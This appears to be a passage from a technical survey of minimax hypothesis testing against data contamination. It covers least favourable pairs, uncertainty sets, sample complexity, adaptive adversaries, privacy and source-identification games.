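Huber and Strassen describe their condition as "in a certain sense also necessary". Suppose that for every single alternative the analyst might consider, a set contains a worst null. In outline, for any A and B we can pick an alternative for which the outcomes in A ∩ B are the strongest evidence and the rest of A ∪ B comes next. The worst null P* then reaches the limit on both A ∩ B and A ∪ B, so the left side of the condition equals P*(A ∪ B) + P*(A ∩ B). This sum equals P*(A) + P*(B), which cannot exceed v(A) + v(B), so the condition holds. Bednarski (1982)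 proved a closely related converse.

A particular pair of hypotheses can have a least favourable pair without meeting this condition, though. For example, the normal distributions with mean at most −1 and those with mean at least +1 have one, even though these sets leave out most of the distributions that v allows. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) likewise treats the theorem as a very useful sufficient condition for two hypotheses to be testable, but not a necessary one.

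Some neighbourhoods now in common use lack the required structure, although Huber and Strassen wrote in 1973 that all those then in common use had it. *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2014) cites a 1980 result of Lucien Birgé that balls in the Hellinger distance, which is based on an f-divergence, have no least favourable pair. Contamination and total variation sets can have several least favourable pairs, but these all give the same likelihood ratio.

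### Density bands

In a density band, the adversary may choose any distribution whose probabilities lie between a lower bound P₋(x) and an upper bound P₊(x). This suits an analyst whose estimate of a distribution has a margin of error that varies with x.

Bands have the alternating property. Gül writes that this was long unclear, but the proof is short. The highest probability a band allows an event A is the smaller of two numbers: the sum of the upper bounds inside A, and 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds outside A. Each number on its own satisfies the condition with equality, so the condition holds when the same one is smaller for both A and B. If the first is smaller for A and the second for B, the condition still holds, because the upper bounds on the outcomes in A but not in B add up to at least as much as the lower bounds on those outcomes. The band also contains every distribution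 that stays within v, so the theorem applies.

The least favourable pair satisfies

P*(x) = min(P₊(x), max(c₀·Q*(x), P₋(x))),

Q*(x) = min(Q₊(x), max(c₁·P*(x), Q₋(x))).

Each distribution is a scaled copy of the other, held at the edge of its band wherever scaling would take it outside. To compute the pair, the analyst starts from a guess and applies the two formulas in turn, choosing the scaling factors c₀ and c₁ each time so that the probabilities add up to 1. Kassam had found the pair much earlier, but in a form with four cases and six constants to check. Fauß and colleagues think this complexity may be why the model fell out of use.

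The contamination model is a band with lower bound (1 − ε)P(x) and no upper bound. Adding an upper bound can make extreme false readings too rare to justify clipping, so the best test sometimes only reduces the weight of extreme readings. It can also ignore readings near the middle. Gül gives an example with two normal distributions with variance 4 and lower bounds of 0.8 times the nominal density. When the upper bounds are 1.5 times the nominal density, the test ignores readings around zero. When they are 20 times, the test is practically the same as Huber's.

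### Why relative entropy balls have no such pair

A relative entropy ball contains every distribution P′ with D(P′||P) at most some budget. It describes an adversary or a modelling error that shifts all the data a little rather than replacing a few readings completely.

The capacity of such a ball is 2-alternating, because v(A) is an increasing, concave function of P(A). But the ball again leaves out some distributions whose probabilities never exceed v. To raise the probability of A as far as the ball permits, the adversary must multiply all the nominal probabilities inside A by one factor and all those outside A by another. Any other change uses some of the allowed distance from P on differences that do not affect the probability of A. A second event inside A requires the two factors to be applied to different sets of outcomes, so no distribution in a small ball is worst for both events.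 With only two outcomes, as with a coin, there is no such second event and the worst-case pair exists.

For a single observation at a fixed threshold, the game can still be solved, as Levy showed in 2009 and Gül and Zoubir in 2017. Let φ(x) be the probability that the analyst rejects on seeing x. The null that maximises false alarms multiplies P(x) by a factor proportional to e^(sφ(x)), where s grows with the budget. The worst alternative multiplies Q(x) by a factor proportional to e^(s(1 − φ(x))). If P and Q are mirror images and have equal budgets, s and the constants of proportionality are the same for both, so

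Q*(x)/P*(x) = L(x)·e^(s(1 − 2φ(x))).

If both errors count equally, the analyst's best reply is to reject where this ratio is above 1 and accept where it is below 1. Where it equals 1 the analyst may randomise, and setting it to 1 gives

φ(x) = 1/2 + ln L(x)/(2s)

as long as ln L(x) is between −s and s. Below that range the analyst always accepts, and above it always rejects.

In the normal example, a budget of 0.1 bits corresponds to s = 1. The probability of rejection then rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5. The worst-case error is 29.7%, compared with 30.8% for the plain cut-off at 0 and 15.9% without an adversary.

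This solution does not extend to several observations. Under the worst pair, about 30% of readings fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where P* and Q* are equal, so each of these readings contributes only a factor of 1 to a product of likelihood ratios. The single-observation test, however, rejects with probability 0.9 at 0.4 and 0.1 at −0.4. As Gül points out, the information contained in this randomisation does not carry over to the product. The adversary's best reply also changes, because the benefit of shifting one reading now depends on the values of the others. The worst distributions therefore depend on the threshold and the number of observations, and there is no convenient criterion for finding them.

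Fauß and colleagues describe a way round this. For every ball and threshold, there is a density band with the same worst-case pair for one observation, and within the band that pair remains the worst case for any number of observations. In the normal example, the band runs from 0.80 to 2.16 times the nominal density. The analyst gets an exact minimax test for the band, but the band and the ball contain different sets of distributions.

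Neither set is suitable if the adversary can replace readings. With the pair above, a reading of 50 contributes 99 to the log likelihood ratio, but Huber's test with 5% contamination caps this contribution at 1.89. A null that put 1% of its probability above 50 would be about 19 bits from the nominal null, far outside a ball of 0.1 bits. Fauß and colleagues advise choosing the set based on an honest assessment of the uncertainty, not mathematical convenience.

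### Sets built around training samples

An analyst who has only a few training samples of each hypothesis faces another difficulty. The observed frequencies give probability zero to everything between the sample points, and a relative entropy ball around them contains only distributions on those same points. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

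W(P, P′) = min Σ γ(x, y)·c(x, y).

Here c(x, y) is the distance from x to y, γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans γ that turn P into P′. The uncertainty set for each hypothesis contains all distributions within a radius θ of its training sample. Limiting the distance of every move, instead of the average distance, gives a different set, which suits adversarial inputs to classifiers.

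These sets contain infinitely many distributions, but for one observation and equally weighted errors the search for the worst pair is a finite problem. Pool the training points of both hypotheses as z₁, …, z_N, and let P̂ᵢ be the share of the null's training sample at zᵢ. The unknowns are the worst-case probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ and a transport plan for each hypothesis. The program is

maximise Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

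subject to Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = P̂ᵢ, Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = pⱼ and Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ·c(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ θ,

with the same constraints for q, using its own sample, plan and radius, and with no negative values. The quantity to maximise is the lowest sum of the two errors that any test can achieve, and the problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. It is enough to consider the training points because probability from two points that is to meet somewhere can meet at one of those two points. By the triangle inequality, a meeting place elsewhere never costs less.

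In the paper's small example, the null has one training point at −2, the alternative has two at 1 and 3, and both radii are 1. The worst null has probabilities of 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03 at −2, 1 and 3, and the worst alternative has 0.29, 0.28 and 0.43. The two are equal at 1, but the analyst can't break the tie arbitrarily, because the best test accepts the null there with probability 0.4. Moving the null's probability from −2 to 1 then gains the adversary 0.6 over a distance of 3, and moving it to 3 gains 1 over a distance of 5, so both moves gain 0.2 per unit of distance. With any other tie-break, one move would gain more per unit of distance than the other. The two worst-case errors are 0.2 and 0.4, and their sum of 0.6 matches the value of the program.

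If the radius is too small, the test overfits the training sample. If it is too large, the test becomes too conservative or the sets intersect. The authors look for a radius at which the sets probably contain some pair whose best test is also the best test for the true distributions. A sufficient radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training samples and d is the dimension of the data. In 100 dimensions, doubling the sample reduces this radius by less than 1%. This rate is a worst case, and in the experiments the authors chose the radius by cross-validation.

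The first experiment used mixtures of normal distributions in 100 dimensions, with ten training samples per hypothesis. The robust test misclassified 21% of single observations, compared with 26% for a fitted mixture model and 42% for a small neural network. With a majority vote over ten observations, the error rates were 5.8% for the robust test and 8.5% for the mixture model. The advantage was much smaller on handwritten digits with five training images per class, where the robust test had an error rate of 35.7%, compared with 36.7% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The robust test also detected changes between walking and jogging in accelerometer data sooner than a standard method with the same false alarm rate. The method performed well with small samples in these experiments, but none of them included an adversary.

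The program also does not give a worst-case pair for many observations. For several observations, the paper uses the majority vote. Its bound on the vote's error shrinks with more data only if the worst-case sum of errors for one observation is below one half, so it would not shrink in the small example, where that sum is 0.6.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add two practical objections. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of training points, and the solution defines the test only at those points. If the test is extended to the rest of the space by smoothing, it can lose its minimax optimality. They instead train a neural network to move the data towards a continuous worst-case distribution. The Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost, also gives continuous solutions, though Xu and colleagues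 consider it better suited to low dimensions. Another variant measures distance by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points. According to Magesh and colleagues, the tests built on these two distances were evaluated in experiments but had no guarantee on the worst-case error.

### From large samples back to small ones

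Where no pair is worst for every sample size, the analyst can still look for a test with the best worst-case error exponent. For two known distributions, the best exponent for the sum of the two errors depends on the affinity,

Σ Q(x)^u·P(x)^(1 − u), with u between 0 and 1.

It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the affinity, minimised over u. The adversary wants a large affinity, so the asymptotic problem is to maximise the affinity over the permitted pairs, then minimise the result over u.

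Gül proves that whenever a minimax test for finite samples exists, it coincides with the solution of this asymptotic problem. A pair that is least favourable for every sample size minimises all f-divergences with a smooth f, so it maximises the affinity for every u. If no other pair maximises the affinity at the relevant u, this pair is the only asymptotic solution.

The analyst can derive finite-sample tests with ordinary calculus by writing down the conditions for a maximum of the affinity, with a multiplier for each constraint, and solving them. Huber had to guess the form of his pair and then verify it, whereas in Gül's derivation for total variation sets the clipping of the likelihood ratio follows from the conditions. When P and Q are mirror images and the two sets are equally large, exchanging the hypotheses leaves the problem unchanged, so the clipping levels multiply to 1 and there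 is one fewer unknown. In the normal example, a total variation set with ε = 0.089 gives the same clipping levels as a contamination set with ε = 0.1, though their least favourable pairs differ.

If the maximising pair changes with u, the result also shows that no pair can be least favourable for every sample size. Gül finds that the pair changes for sets that limit the mean and mean square of the data, and for sets that limit the probabilities of a few regions. For these sets he computes the asymptotic solution numerically on a grid. If the pair stays the same for all u, the analyst still has to verify dominance, because this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

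### Three or more hypotheses

With two hypotheses, the adversary has only one pair to make harder to tell apart, but with three, false readings that make the first hypothesis look more like the second may make it look less like the third. Which confusion does the most harm depends on how serious each mistake is and on the evidence so far, so no single choice of distributions is worst in every respect.

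Fauß and colleagues illustrate this with three normal distributions with variance 4 and means 3 apart, under 25% contamination. They look for the three permitted distributions that minimise a weighted sum of two relative entropies, one from the second distribution to the first and one from the third to the first. Changing the weights changes the solution, shifting probability towards a different hypothesis each time. They conclude that no useful uncertainty model has distributions that minimise all such measures at once.

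A game with one observation and fixed losses can still have a saddle point. Magesh and colleagues prove this for any number of hypotheses when the uncertainty sets constrain the averages of chosen functions of the data. They compute the exact test when there are finitely many outcomes and an approximation otherwise.

For larger samples, one practical approach is to run Huber's test on every pair of hypotheses. This gives some protection but not a minimax guarantee. When the third hypothesis is true, the test between the first and the second receives data from outside both of its uncertainty sets, and it was not designed for such data.

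Exact minimax optimality returns if the analyst may decide after each observation whether to stop. Fauß and colleagues measure the cost of such a test by the expected number of observations plus a weighted sum of the error probabilities. Let z be the list of current likelihood ratios. The lowest cost from that point on is

ρ(z) = min(g(z), 1 + D(z)),

where g(z) is the cost of stopping and deciding now, 1 is the price of another observation, and D(z) is the highest expected cost that the adversary can bring about by choosing the distributions for that observation. The analyst finds those worst distributions and stops if g(z) is no larger than 1 + D(z). Otherwise the analyst takes another observation, updates z with the likelihood ratios of the worst distributions, and repeats the calculation. The long test thus becomes a series of one-observation games, each with well-defined worst distributions.

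When the worst-case distributions change with the data, the analyst cannot fix a single likelihood ratio in advance. According to *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018), this can happen even with two hypotheses. The adversary always pushes the running total in the same direction when the test has one threshold, but with an upper and a lower threshold, the more harmful direction can depend on the current total.

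Fauß and colleagues consider observations between −1 and 1. Under one hypothesis the distribution is uniform, and under the other two its density lies within a band tilted to the left or to the right. The test keeps each error probability at about 1% and minimises the expected number of observations when the uniform hypothesis is true. At the start, the worst distributions for the two tilted hypotheses are mirror images that coincide around zero and together resemble the uniform distribution. When the evidence strongly favours the uniform hypothesis, these two distributions differ more from each other and have more probability near the ends of the range, which weakens the evidence from observations there.

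Computing such a test requires finding the function ρ for every possible z, either by solving coupled integral equations or by linear programming, and then solving a new optimisation problem after each observation. In 2021 Fauß and colleagues reported that the method quickly became too complex beyond simple examples, and they judged the extra work worthwhile only in special cases.

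## How much extra data does the adversary cost?

An analyst who guards against false data usually needs more observations. The usual measure is sample complexity, the smallest number of observations with which some test can keep the sum of its two worst-case error probabilities at or below 1/10. The 1/10 threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one raises the sample complexity only by a logarithmic factor.

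When a least favourable pair exists, the analyst needs as many observations as it takes to tell P* from Q*. That number is roughly one over the squared Hellinger distance between them,

h² = Σ (√P*(x) − √Q*(x))²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

The Hellinger distance, unlike the total variation distance, has a simple formula for n independent observations. Multiplying out the square in its definition gives h² = 2 − 2Σ√(P*(x)·Q*(x)) for one observation, so the sum of square roots is 1 − h²/2. For n observations, the corresponding sum is (1 − h²/2)^n. The lowest total error of any test is the sum of min(P*, Q*) over all possible samples. Since the smaller of two probabilities never exceeds the square root of their product, this error is at most (1 − h²/2)^n, which falls below 1/10 by the time n reaches 4.6/h². A total error of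 1/10 also requires a total variation distance of at least 0.9 between the two distributions of n observations. That distance is at most h√n, so n must be at least 0.81/h².

In the normal example, h² is 0.79 for clean data and 0.48 for Huber's pair at 5% contamination. The adversary therefore raises the amount of data needed by roughly 65%.

### Adding, replacing and deleting

Vallinayagam and colleagues study how sample complexity depends on ε in Huber's contamination model, which they also call additive, and in his total variation model. They add a third model, subtractive contamination, in which the adversary can only delete readings, choosing them by their values, and the analyst sees the rest. Its uncertainty set contains every P′ with P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)P(x) for all x, which means the adversary can delete at most a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the data.

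The best test against deletion is also a clipped likelihood ratio test, except that it sometimes leaves the ratio unclipped for outcomes that are possible under only one hypothesis. It does so when their total probability is above ε/(1 + ε), because the adversary then cannot delete them all, and a single remaining one identifies the true hypothesis.

Let T be the total variation distance between P and Q. If ε is at most T/4, the sample complexity in all three models lies between about 1/T and 1/T². The upper limit comes from a test that counts the readings for which Q(x) is greater than P(x). The probability of such a reading differs by T between the hypotheses, and the adversary can close at most 2ε of that gap, which is no more than half. Detecting the rest takes about 1/T² readings. So contamination at these levels at most squares the amount of data needed, up to a constant factor.

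### A small rise in ε

An example with three outcomes shows how abruptly that can happen. For a small number η, the null gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5 − 10η, 0.5 + 8η and 2η, and the alternative gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Outcome 3 is rare, but without contamination it occurs only under the null. Under total variation contamination, the adversary can subtract ε from the probability of outcome 3 under the null and add ε to it under the alternative. The figures below are for η equal to one in a million.

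| ε (per million) | Rate of 3s under P* (per million) | Rate of 3s under Q* (per million) | 1/h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 million |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 99 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 billion |

Raising ε from 0.9 to 1 per million multiplies the data needed by almost 160. At 1 per million, a 3 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the analyst has to rely on outcomes 1 and 2. Each of their probabilities still differs by 8η between the hypotheses, but an outcome with probability a under one hypothesis and b under the other adds about (a − b)²/4a to h². This is tiny for outcomes that occur half the time, and a much smaller difference in the probability of a rare outcome adds far more.

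The ratio grows as η shrinks. The analyst needs about 100/η observations if ε is 10% below η, but about 1/(64η²) if ε equals η. The amount of data needed still jumps at ε = η even if the relative shortfall shrinks with η. If ε falls short of η by η^(1+t), with t between 0 and 1/2, the data needed are proportional to 1/η^(1+2t) instead of 1/η². The two amounts therefore differ by a polynomial factor, proportional to 1/η^(1−2t).

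The two uncertainty sets do not meet until ε = 5η, so their meeting does not explain the jump. The jump also does not depend on outcome 3 being impossible under the alternative, since Vallinayagam and colleagues get the same result when its probabilities are 3η and η.

They also prove that changing ε by order ε² never changes the sample complexity by more than a constant factor. For deletion, slightly larger changes can cause jumps, so this threshold is exact. For the other two models, the known jumps need changes larger than about ε^(3/2), and what happens between ε² and ε^(3/2) is unknown. Because of the jumps, a simple formula for the sample complexity in terms of P, Q and ε is unlikely, and no general procedure can turn a test for contamination ε into one for 1.01ε using only a constant factor more data.

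### When contamination is nearly harmless

If ε is at most h²/9, where h² is now the squared Hellinger distance between the nominal distributions P and Q, contamination raises the sample complexity by at most a constant factor. A sample of 1/h² observations then contains at most 1/9 contaminated observations on average. The proof uses the fact that the squared Hellinger distance is at most twice the total variation distance. Contamination can therefore move P and Q by at most √(2ε) each in Hellinger distance, which is too little to make them equal when ε is at most h²/9.

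In the normal example, h²/9 is 0.087, so 5% contamination is within the limit. That limit becomes very small when the two means are very close together. But for two normal distributions with the same variance and nearby means, T² is about 0.64h², so the upper bound of about 1/T² observations is not much more than the 1/h² that clean data require. The adversary can therefore increase the number of observations needed by at most a constant factor for any ε up to T/4. Large increases require hypotheses that differ mainly in rare outcomes, such as the 3s in the example.

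### If the analyst gets ε wrong

An analyst often knows only a range for ε. The uncertainty sets grow with ε, so the set for the largest ε in the range contains all the others, and the minimax test for that ε is minimax for the whole range. But using this test can waste a lot of data. In the three-outcome example, an analyst who allows for 1 false reading per million when the true rate is 0.9 per million collects about 160 times as much data as necessary.

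Underestimating ε can be worse. Suppose the analyst designs the test for 0.9 per million, but the true level is 1 per million. The test is designed for 3s at a rate of 1.1 per million under the null and 0.9 under the alternative, so a rate above about 0.997 in effect counts as evidence for the null. At the true level, the adversary can produce 3s at a rate of 1 per million under both hypotheses, so they count toward the null even when the alternative is true. Outcomes 1 and 2 still favor the correct hypothesis, but too weakly to offset this. The test needs about 270 million observations to meet its target at 0.9 per million. With that many observations at the true level, it does little better than a coin toss, and the probability of a missed detection approaches 1 as more data arrive.

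Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible in all three models, even when the error in ε is a vanishing fraction of ε. Estimation can tolerate larger errors. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) study data in which each reading has its own known probability of being false. Their guarantees for estimating a mean still hold if the analyst knows these probabilities only to within a constant factor.

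### Comparing the three adversaries

For the same ε, the total variation adversary is the strongest, because the total variation set contains the other two sets. In the three-outcome example, this adversary can make outcome 3 useless at ε = η by deleting 3s under the null and adding them under the alternative. An adversary who can only add 3s, or only delete them, needs an ε of about 2η to do the same. At ε = η, the analyst therefore needs about 1/η² observations against the total variation adversary, but only about 1/η against either of the others.

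Once ε is rescaled, the models turn out to be nearly equivalent. Write n_add, n_sub and n_TV for the three sample complexities, and ≲ for "at most a constant times". For ε up to T/4 and any fixed δ > 0,

n_add(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_add(2ε),

n_sub(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_sub((2 + δ)ε),

n_sub(ε) ≲ n_add(ε) ≲ n_sub((1 + δ)ε),

where the comparisons with deletion also require ε to be small enough for the chosen δ. The constants do not depend on P or Q. The factor of 2 is the best possible in general, and the example shows that the comparisons with deletion fail without the extra δ.

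Vallinayagam and colleagues compare the additive and total variation models through the levels at which their tests clip. They can't simply show that one adversary can imitate the other given a larger ε, because for some hypotheses no constant multiple of ε makes the additive set contain the total variation set. If both tests clip at the same levels, the squared Hellinger distances of their least favourable pairs differ by at most a factor of 2. The total variation test for ε/2 clips no more tightly than the additive test for ε, and looser clipping can only increase the Hellinger distance. So n_TV(ε/2) is at most a constant times n_add(ε).

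The equivalence fails for some adversaries. If P′(x) must stay between (1 − Cε)P(x) and (1 + Cε)P(x) for some constant C, the adversary cannot add 3s under the alternative or delete most of them under the null, so the analyst needs only about 1/η observations, however large C is.

### Does it help to see the whole sample first?

So far the adversary has been oblivious. An adaptive adversary sees all n readings and then changes up to εn of them. When the two distributions are known, adaptivity gives the adversary almost no advantage. In each of the three models, the sample complexity against an adaptive adversary at level ε lies, up to constants, between the oblivious sample complexities at (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε, for any fixed δ > 0.

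The lower bound holds because the adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one with a slightly lower level. The number of readings the oblivious adversary changes varies by chance, but in a large enough sample it almost never exceeds εn.

The upper bound depends on clipping the likelihood ratio. If the test clips it at a and b, one altered reading can change the sum of the log likelihood ratios by at most ln b − ln a, so an adaptive adversary with εn changes can shift the sum by at most εn times that amount. In the total variation model, every change by the least favourable oblivious adversary shifts the sum by the maximum, because it moves a reading from beyond one clipping level to beyond the other. With a level of (1 + δ)ε, this adversary makes at least εn such changes in almost every large sample, so if the test withstands it, the test also withstands the adaptive adversary. Seeing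 the data doesn't help the adaptive adversary, because the most harmful change to a reading is the same whatever the other readings are.

Both arguments need samples larger than about 1/ε, which the analyst needs anyway unless ε is below about h²/9. For smaller ε, Vallinayagam and colleagues use a different test, based on the average of

(√P(x) − √Q(x))/(√P(x) + √Q(x)).

Each term lies between −1 and 1, so altering a fraction ε of the readings moves the average by at most 2ε. The expected averages under the two hypotheses differ by exactly h². If ε is at most h²/8, 320/h² readings are enough even against an adaptive adversary.

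"Almost nothing" refers to ε, not to the amount of data. If the sample complexity jumps between ε and (1 + δ)ε, the analyst may still need far more samples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, though never more than the square of the oblivious sample complexity, up to a constant.

### Testing a mean in many dimensions

In another standard problem, seeing the data does help the adversary. Each observation is a list of d numbers. Under the null, they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the alternative, their means form a vector of length at least m in an unknown direction. Without an adversary, the analyst can reject the null when the average of the observations is too long a vector. This test takes about √d/m² observations, far fewer than the d/m² needed to estimate the mean. But even if the analyst discards obvious outliers, one false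 observation can make the test fail.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, worked out the sample complexity of the best tests, up to logarithmic factors. Against an adaptive adversary it is the larger of

√d/m² and dε²/m⁴.

Against an oblivious one it is the largest of

√d/m², dε³/m⁴ and min(d^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/m^(8/3), dε/m²).

With a million dimensions, m = 0.1 and 1% contamination, these formulas give 100,000 observations for clean data, 215,000 against an oblivious adversary and a million against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the dimension is large enough compared with 1/m and 1/ε, the ratio of the adaptive figure to the oblivious one approaches 1/ε, which is 100 at 1% contamination.

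The average of the honest observations always points in some direction by chance. An adversary who sees it can add observations that lean the same way, which lengthens the average and makes a true null look false. An oblivious adversary doesn't know this direction, and in high dimensions a guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. Canonne and colleagues confirm that the gap between the two adversaries comes from seeing the data rather than from deleting observations, since it remains when the adaptive adversary can only add them.

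This is consistent with the result for two known distributions. If the analyst knew the direction of the mean, the data would reduce to one number per observation, and the clipping argument would apply. When the direction is unknown, the alternative contains distributions with opposite means, and an even mixture of two such distributions has mean zero, like the null. No single likelihood ratio covers all the directions. The analyst has to check whether the observations agree with one another, so the harm one false observation can do depends on the rest of the sample. Vallinayagam and colleagues also note this difference, describing the mean problem as non-convex.

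More general results limit how large such gaps can be. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) proved that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are effectively equivalent for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, and for all algorithms when the adversary can only add data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends this to many other kinds of corruption by converting any method that works against an oblivious adversary into one that works against an adaptive one. The new method takes a larger sample and runs the original method on a random part of it. Equivalence here allows the sample size to grow by a polynomial factor and by a power of the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. The gap in mean testing is polynomial, so it is compatible with these results.

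The test that exploits an oblivious adversary's ignorance of the data takes too long to run in practice. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that matches the adaptive sample complexity, and strong evidence that no fast test does better even against an oblivious adversary. They suggest that keeping data secret could be a partial defence against an adversary who plants false records in a training set. For this problem, though, secrecy would reduce the data needed only if the analyst could run the slow test.

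### A paradox about privacy

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one person in the data. A randomised test is γ-private if changing one observation never multiplies the probability of either decision by more than e^γ. Privacy is close to robustness, since both require that a few observations have little effect on the result. Changing k observations multiplies the probabilities by at most e^(kγ), so a γ-private test on n observations tolerates around 1/γ false ones, or a fraction of about 1/(nγ). Conversely, an analyst can turn a test that tolerates a fraction ε into a γ-private test with γ about 1/(nε). Both conversions lose only constant factors.

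Halving γ at most roughly doubles the sample complexity of private testing, but the sample complexity of robust testing jumps. This seems inconsistent with privacy and robustness being equivalent.

Vallinayagam and colleagues resolve the paradox by pointing out that ε corresponds to 1/(nγ), not to γ alone. Let γ*(n) be the smallest γ, and so the strongest privacy, that a good test can offer with n observations. To tolerate a fraction ε of false readings, the analyst needs n·γ*(n) to be at most about 1/ε. Over some ranges of n, γ*(n) falls in proportion to 1/n, so extra data improve privacy but leave n·γ*(n) unchanged, and the test can't tolerate a larger fraction of false readings.

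In one example from the privacy literature, T is a small number and h² is about T^(3/2). If T is 1 in 10,000, a test with anywhere from one million to 100 million observations tolerates contamination of about one in a million. Above 100 million observations, the tolerable level soon rises to about 1 in 10,000. An analyst who wants to tolerate slightly more than one in a million may therefore need 100 times as much data, even though the privacy curve has no such jump. The conversions are accurate only to within constant factors, so they do not reveal the jumps that much smaller changes in ε can cause.

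### Are minimax tests too pessimistic?

Critics object that a protected test needs extra data even when nobody attacks. How much extra depends heavily on the hypotheses. In the normal example with 5% contamination, the clipped test needs two or three more honest readings to match the ordinary test's accuracy with 20. In the three-outcome example, the test for ε = η ignores 3s, so with honest data it needs about 30 billion observations, while an analyst who trusts the 3s needs about a million. Whether that is excessive depends on whether someone could realistically be planting 3s.

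Fauß and colleagues concede that minimax tests are a bad choice if the aim is the best possible performance under ideal conditions, but they argue that reliability often matters more. If a smoke detector has to work for years in a dusty basement, its sensitivity in the laboratory matters little. A minimax test is meant to perform acceptably under every distribution in the uncertainty set, not only in the worst case.

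Another objection to minimax tests is that the analyst should learn the true distribution instead of guarding against every possible one. Fauß and colleagues agree when the uncertainty is limited to a few parameters that the data can determine. When whole distributions are uncertain, or conditions change too fast, they expect a minimax test to do better. They also warn against relying on methods that are optimal only with unlimited data, because real samples are usually far too small for that guarantee to be useful. An adversary can also behave well while the analyst is learning and change tactics afterwards.

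These replies depend on the analyst having chosen a sensible uncertainty set. If the set is too large, the test becomes so cautious that it works badly in normal conditions, which Fauß and colleagues call over-robustification. The set may be too large if the clipped ratio is close to 1 for most of the data, or if the decision often depends on the randomisation. But the analyst can't determine ε from these signs, and the three-outcome example shows how much harm a small mistake in either direction can do.

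Fauß and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with simulated radar images of rough ground containing nine buried or exposed targets. They fitted the nominal distributions to images with one degree of roughness, then tested the detectors on ground where the roughness varied. When all the detectors were set to find about the same share of target pixels, both robust tests raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary likelihood ratio test. The test that allowed for 40% contamination, a deliberately high figure, raised the fewest. However, it marked noticeably smaller areas around two targets, and would probably have missed them in slightly worse conditions. They advise against raising ε any further. The mismatch came from the terrain, so the simulation measures the value of caution against an inaccurate model, not against an opponent.

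## What if the adversary edits the data after seeing them?

The adaptive adversary of the previous section could replace a small fraction of the readings with anything. Someone who retouches a photograph to hide its origin can change every pixel, but must keep the picture close to the original. Barni (2012) modelled this situation as a game in *A game theoretic approach to source identification with known statistics*, and Barni and Tondi (2013) treated it more fully as a problem in image forensics in *The Source Identification Game*.

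In this game, a source produces a sequence of n symbols by drawing each one independently from the same distribution over a finite alphabet, such as the 256 grey levels of a pixel. If the null is true, that distribution is P and the analyst receives the sequence unedited. If the alternative is true, the distribution is some other Q, and the adversary sees the whole sequence first and may edit it. The total distortion of an edit is the sum of the distortions from changing individual symbols, and it may not exceed nΔ, where Δ is the distortion budget per symbol. For binary data where each flip adds a distortion of 1, Δ is the maximum share of symbols that the adversary may flip.

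The analyst chooses an acceptance region, the set of sequences for which they accept the null. The false alarm probability must be at most 2^(−λn), where λ is now the false alarm exponent. The payoff is the probability of missed detection.

Barni and Tondi found this game too difficult to solve in full, so they let the analyst use only the number of times each symbol occurs, not the order of the symbols. They call this the limited-resources assumption and take it from work on hidden marks in digital media by Merhav and Sabbag (2007), *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources*.

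### Types

The type of a sequence is the list of its symbol frequencies. The sequence 0110111101, for example, has three 0s and seven 1s, so its type is (0.3, 0.7). Under the limited-resources assumption, the analyst accepts or rejects all sequences of the same type together.

There are far fewer types than sequences. Each symbol occurs between 0 and n times in a sequence of length n, so an alphabet of k symbols has at most (n + 1)^k types. A thousand binary symbols can form 2^1000 sequences but only 1,001 types.

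The probability that the null source produces a given type R depends almost entirely on the relative entropy D(R||P):

2^(−nD(R||P))/(n + 1)^k ≤ P(type R) ≤ 2^(−nD(R||P)).

Both bounds come from comparing P with a source whose true distribution is R. Every sequence of type R is exactly 2^(nD(R||P)) times less probable under P than under R. Under R, these sequences have total probability at most 1, which gives the upper bound. Type R is also the most probable type under R, and there are at most (n + 1)^k types, so its probability under R is at least 1/(n + 1)^k, which gives the lower bound.

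For long sequences, the factor (n + 1)^k matters little, because it grows only polynomially while the other factor shrinks exponentially.

### The analyst's best rule

Suppose the analyst rejects a type R. The lower bound then says that this type alone contributes at least 2^(−nD(R||P))/(n + 1)^k to the false alarm probability. If

D(R||P) < λ − k·log₂(n + 1)/n,

that contribution is already more than 2^(−λn). Every permitted test must therefore accept all the types that satisfy this inequality. The best test accepts those types and no others.

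Whatever the adversary does, any edited sequence that this test accepts would also be accepted by every other permitted test. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. The rule slightly exceeds the false alarm limit. There are at most (n + 1)^k rejected types, each with probability at most (n + 1)^k·2^(−λn), so the false alarm probability is at most (n + 1)^(2k)·2^(−λn). The exponent still tends to λ as n grows, so the rule is permitted, and dominant, in the limit of long sequences.

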